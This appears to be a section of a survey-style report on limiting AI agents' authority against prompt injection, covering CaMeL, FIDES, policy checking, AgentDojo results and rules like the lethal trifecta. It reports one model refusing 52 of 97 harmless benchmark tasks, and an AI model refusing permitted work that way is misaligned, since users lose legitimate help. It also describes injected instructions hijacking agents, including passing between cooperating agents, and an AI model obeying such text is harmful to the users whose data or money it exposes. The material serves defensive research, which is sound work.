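A sandbox on Ana's laptop can allow or block the assistant's access to the mail server, but it cannot let the assistant archive a newsletter while preventing it from forwarding an invoice, because the two actions look the same at the lowest level. Checking mouse clicks would be no better. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a browser sandbox that instead checks web requests, using information from the site's developers about what each request does.

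The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes several ways to produce the policy. People can write rules by hand, which suits a company with a few well-understood tasks. Conseca uses a model to derive the rules from the user's request and other trusted text. MiniScope picks the permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. Other systems predict what the user would allow from earlier choices. Any of these methods can produce a policy that doesn't match what the user meant, and predictions are least useful when the request is new.

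Another problem with deriving permissions from the plan is that the agent decides how much authority it gets if the system grants whatever the plan needs. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from private records. It could process them on the user's computer or send them to an online service. Both plans produce the report, but the second shows the records to another company.

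A system can check an agent's plan against rules before the agent carries it out. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) turns the plan into a diagram of every path that execution could take. A model checker then searches all the paths for one that breaks a rule, such as a requirement that the agent obtain approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the checker finds one, the agent receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the plan.

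CaMeLoT can also extract rules from plain language. A language model proposes each rule, and an ordinary program rejects it if it is badly formed or names a tool that doesn't exist. But a rule can pass this test and still be wrong. If the model turned "tidy" into "delete everything older than a year", CaMeLoT could confirm that the plan follows that mistaken rule.

### Labels, and why they spread

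Information-flow control addresses the theft of Ana's invoices more directly, because it restricts where data may go after the agent has read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft used it to build an agent, FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). FIDES labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether its source is trusted. Data made from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read every piece may read it.

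Suppose Ana and Ben may read one letter, and Ana and her sister may read another. Only Ana may read a summary of both, so the system would not send it to Ben or the sister. It would also not let a stranger's email determine where a payment goes.

When an ordinary program copies a number out of an email, the system can track that number. A language model processes everything in its context together, and nobody can tell which parts influenced its next sentence, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Under that assumption, once the assistant has read one newsletter, everything it writes is untrusted, and it can no longer send messages, make payments or delete anything. ADEPT-50 had the same problem in 1969, when reading one Secret file meant that even a lunch rota written afterwards was classified Secret.

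FIDES delays the spread by hiding data from the model. It stores an email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the model can send the contents to the accountant without reading them. If the task requires a fact from the email, a second model with no tools reads the text and returns the answer in a fixed form, such as a date or a yes or no, which is too short to hold a long injected instruction.

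Hiding text works best when the steps of a task don't depend on what it says. An assistant told to complete today's items on a to-do list has to read them, and then the labels spread again.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, makes the model write the whole plan before it sees any untrusted text. It builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, with one model that plans and another that reads. Willison (2025) explains the new design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

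1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It puts the email in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts the address. Its answer has to have the form of an email address.
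4. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from the email, so it treats the address as untrusted.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. If Bob's address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

An injected instruction in the email cannot add a step, because the program already exists. It can still make the reading model return the attacker's address, which was the flaw in Willison's original idea. The policy check in step 5 is meant to catch this. CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but they are tags that record where data came from and who may read it, unlike the tokens that Dennis and Van Horn described.

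Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack, and 35 goals for an attacker. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reprint CaMeL's results in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. Across 963 attack attempts on each of two models, one attack succeeded. The share of the user's tasks that CaMeL completed varied widely:

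| Type of task | With Gemini 2.5 Pro | With o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 81.4% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 68.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 74.3% |

CaMeL therefore stops nearly every attack in this benchmark, but its usefulness depends heavily on how well the model writes a complete program in advance. The model has to predict the form of a tool's output before receiving any.

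Outside tests also found that CaMeL left many tasks unfinished. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran it on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 66.7% of them with its policies off and 37.5% with them on, because the policies made many tasks impossible. *SecureClaw* (2026) reported that an adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks and let none of 629 attacks through. The same paper presented a rival system, which completed 59 tasks, and adapting CaMeL may have made it perform worse.

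CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the researchers hid an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent did not obey the instruction, but it pasted the summary containing it into a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Passing instructions and data between agents separately stopped every attack in the researchers' test.

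### Lowering the cost

Later systems recover some of the lost usefulness, mainly by making the labels or the plan less rigid.

| Protection | Tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's policies, on AgentDojo banking tasks | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| The label policy from FIDES, on AgentDojo | 83.7% | 33.2% |
| A policy that tracks where each piece of data came from, on AgentDojo | 83.7% | 62.5% |
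| Kairos, on open-ended tasks | 53.3% | 51.7% |

The two middle rows come from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which tested both policies in the same framework. The label policy forbids important actions once the agent's context contains anything untrusted, and the 29-point difference is a fair measure of how much label spread can hurt performance.

*Kairos* (2026) holds back a suspicious effect and lets the agent continue the rest of its task. It cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but under attack the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% without protection. An attacker who cannot steal anything can therefore still waste the user's time.

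*The LLMbda Calculus* describes RANDORI, an agent that first rehearses its plan in a simulated world, where mistakes do no harm. Before the agent sees any real data, it can also specify in its plan that one untrusted item, such as an account number from a friend's website, is acceptable for one purpose. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

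That case shows a limit of all these systems. The agent did what the user asked with the document the user named. Labels can block every payment that depends on a file, but they don't record whether a bill is genuine.

In TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, the agent writes programs in Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that could release secret data. The user sees the secret text, but the main model receives only a row of asterisks, so labels cannot spread through the model. No secret leaked in 131 trials with each of two models. On AgentDojo, TACIT did much better than CaMeL on travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and much worse on office tasks with o4-mini.

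*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information the agent needs, such as the bill it is supposed to pay, so no agent could finish the task. AgentDojo's scores for usefulness under attack are therefore too low for every system.

Agents that operate a screen are a harder case. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to them with 1.88 times the text processing of an unprotected agent. An adaptation of FIDES added 29.6 times as much because it called the planner again at every step. Attackers could still mislead the model that read the screen, for instance with a fake cookie banner.

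### Asking the user

Most of these systems ask a person to decide when no rule settles the matter. The CaMeL paper warns that users who are constantly asked may start agreeing to everything.

Users of Claude Code, like home users of Windows before them, approved about nine in ten permission prompts, though many of those requests may have deserved approval. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that prompts people click through may create only an illusion of oversight.

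*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes three tiers of approval so that the agent asks the user less often. Reading harmless data would need no approval, changing the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data was involved, and sending email or money would need stronger proof that the user agrees.

Microsoft found that an action's type is not enough to judge its risk, since a restart that is routine on a test machine may be disastrous on a critical one. Its article describes a separate checker that looks at the action, its target, and whether the evidence for the action is current. Microsoft was still building the checker in August 2026. Until it is ready, Microsoft's production systems let the agent read freely, require approval for every change, and block deletions.

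A second remedy is to ensure that only the approved action happens. In Zhou and Zhang's SUDP system, the user approves a standard description of an operation, and a separate program that holds the credentials carries out only that operation. Without this restriction, an assistant could describe one payment to Ana and make a different one.

### "Book the cheapest flight and tell my sister"

Suppose Ana gives her assistant this instruction, and the assistant already knows the destination. The task involves her calendar, the web, her money and her contacts. The table lists a narrow set of grants and the harm a stranger could still do by planting a line of text where the assistant will read it.

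| What the assistant may do | When the grant should end | What an injected line could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read whether Ana is free on the possible dates | When she has agreed on dates | A false invitation could make her look busy on the cheapest day |
| Search for flights on three named sites | When she has chosen a flight | A listing could give a false price or claim that rival flights are full |
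| Give the airline her name and passport number | When the airline confirms the booking | Little, if the system fixes the airline's address in advance |
| Make one payment to that airline, up to an agreed price | After one use, or after an hour | Steer the money to a worse flight below the limit |
| Look up her sister's address | After one lookup | Nothing, if the address comes only from Ana's contacts |
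| Send her sister one message | After one use | Put a false time or a harmful link in the message |

With these grants, a stranger could no longer obtain Ana's invoices, pay himself or write to anyone else on her behalf. The remaining risk is mostly deception about flights, some of which a person booking by hand also faces.

The message to her sister is the weakest point. If the assistant copies the airline's confirmation page into it, any planted text is copied too. It would be safer to have the reading model extract only the flight number, date and time, each in a fixed form, and to build the message from those. The message would then have no place for the link, although it could still contain a false time.

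A strict label policy would block the flight search, because Ana's free dates come from her private calendar and the flight sites have to receive them. Ana, or a rule written for this kind of task, has to release the chosen dates and keep the rest of the calendar private.

CaMeL could compare the prices safely, because finding the lowest number in a list is ordinary code. It would do worse if the airline's page unexpectedly included questions about seats or luggage, since the program has no step for them. The assistant would have to write a new plan or give up.

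Ana asked for the cheapest flight, but she may not want it if it leaves at four in the morning. A single question before the payment, showing the flight, the total price and the recipient of the message, would let her catch this and most of the deceptions in the table. This would be far better than asking her six questions, one for each grant.

### Two rules of thumb

Few people will write grants like these. In June 2025 Willison proposed a simpler test, which he called the lethal trifecta. An agent is dangerous if it can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can obey a stranger's email telling it to send out Ana's invoices. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft, without anyone having to judge whether the model would resist the stranger's instructions.

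Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) covered that November, is a little stricter. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise. Meta's rule counts changing things, so it also covers harm that involves no theft. An assistant that can read Ana's mail and delete messages but not send them passes Willison's test and fails Meta's.

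Booking the flight requires all three properties, but Ana could split the work between two sessions. One would search the web, given only the dates. The other would hold her card and contacts and never open a website. The second session should receive only the flight's number, date and price. If it received the first session's full notes, a planted instruction could travel with them, as happened between the agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested.

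Both rules are easy to remember, and an administrator can often apply them by switching off a tool. But an assistant that reads and replies to mail from strangers already has all three properties, so the rules would forbid much of what people want assistants for, or put a person back in charge of each step. They also don't protect against an agent that simply misunderstands a request. The designs that Willison (2025) discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* also trade capability for safety by preventing an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

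### Whether agents need new kinds of authority

Some of this may be unnecessary if people use existing permissions. Ana could give her assistant its own mail account and a payment card with a low limit. These tools are well tested and don't cause tasks to fail, and Microsoft built its agent's protections largely from familiar parts such as roles, virtual machines and proxies. This may well be enough for payments, but it often isn't for mail and calendars, because the service may offer no permission smaller than the whole account and ordinary permissions treat reading and sending separately. Ordinary permissions also tend to last longer than the task.

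Supporters of per-task authority can point to the theft at the start of this section, which no fixed list of permissions would stop without also stopping Tuesday's errand. The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks, but that loss seems to be shrinking. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, running CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which limits what an agent may pass on to other agents, reported a loss of 8.6 points on AgentDojo in interactive use. *Environment Steering* (2026) found that controls on data flow raised the average share of AgentDojo tasks completed, though they were too restrictive for one model that already did nearly perfectly. The remaining problem is deciding who writes the policies for someone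 like Ana.

Better models may make it unnecessary to limit an agent's authority to one task. Of 949 attacks in the same tests, 36.1% succeeded against the older GPT-4.1 without any protection, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. This is the best evidence for waiting for better models, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that in a large test, attackers who adapted to their targets still broke every leading model covered. Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a benchmark full of attacks, so a cautious model can block as much legitimate work as a strict policy.

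Stronger models also weaken this argument by writing better plans, which makes per-task authority easier to grant. Microsoft's four incidents happened without any attacker. Microsoft expects better models to make such mistakes less often, but it doesn't expect each mistake to do less damage, because the damage depends on what the agent could reach.

Current tests cannot settle the question, because they mostly count what agents did. Zhou and Zhang argue that researchers should also measure the unauthorised actions an agent could have taken. By the usual count, an assistant that had full control of Ana's mail and happened to resist 949 attacks would score the same as one that could not have sent the invoices.
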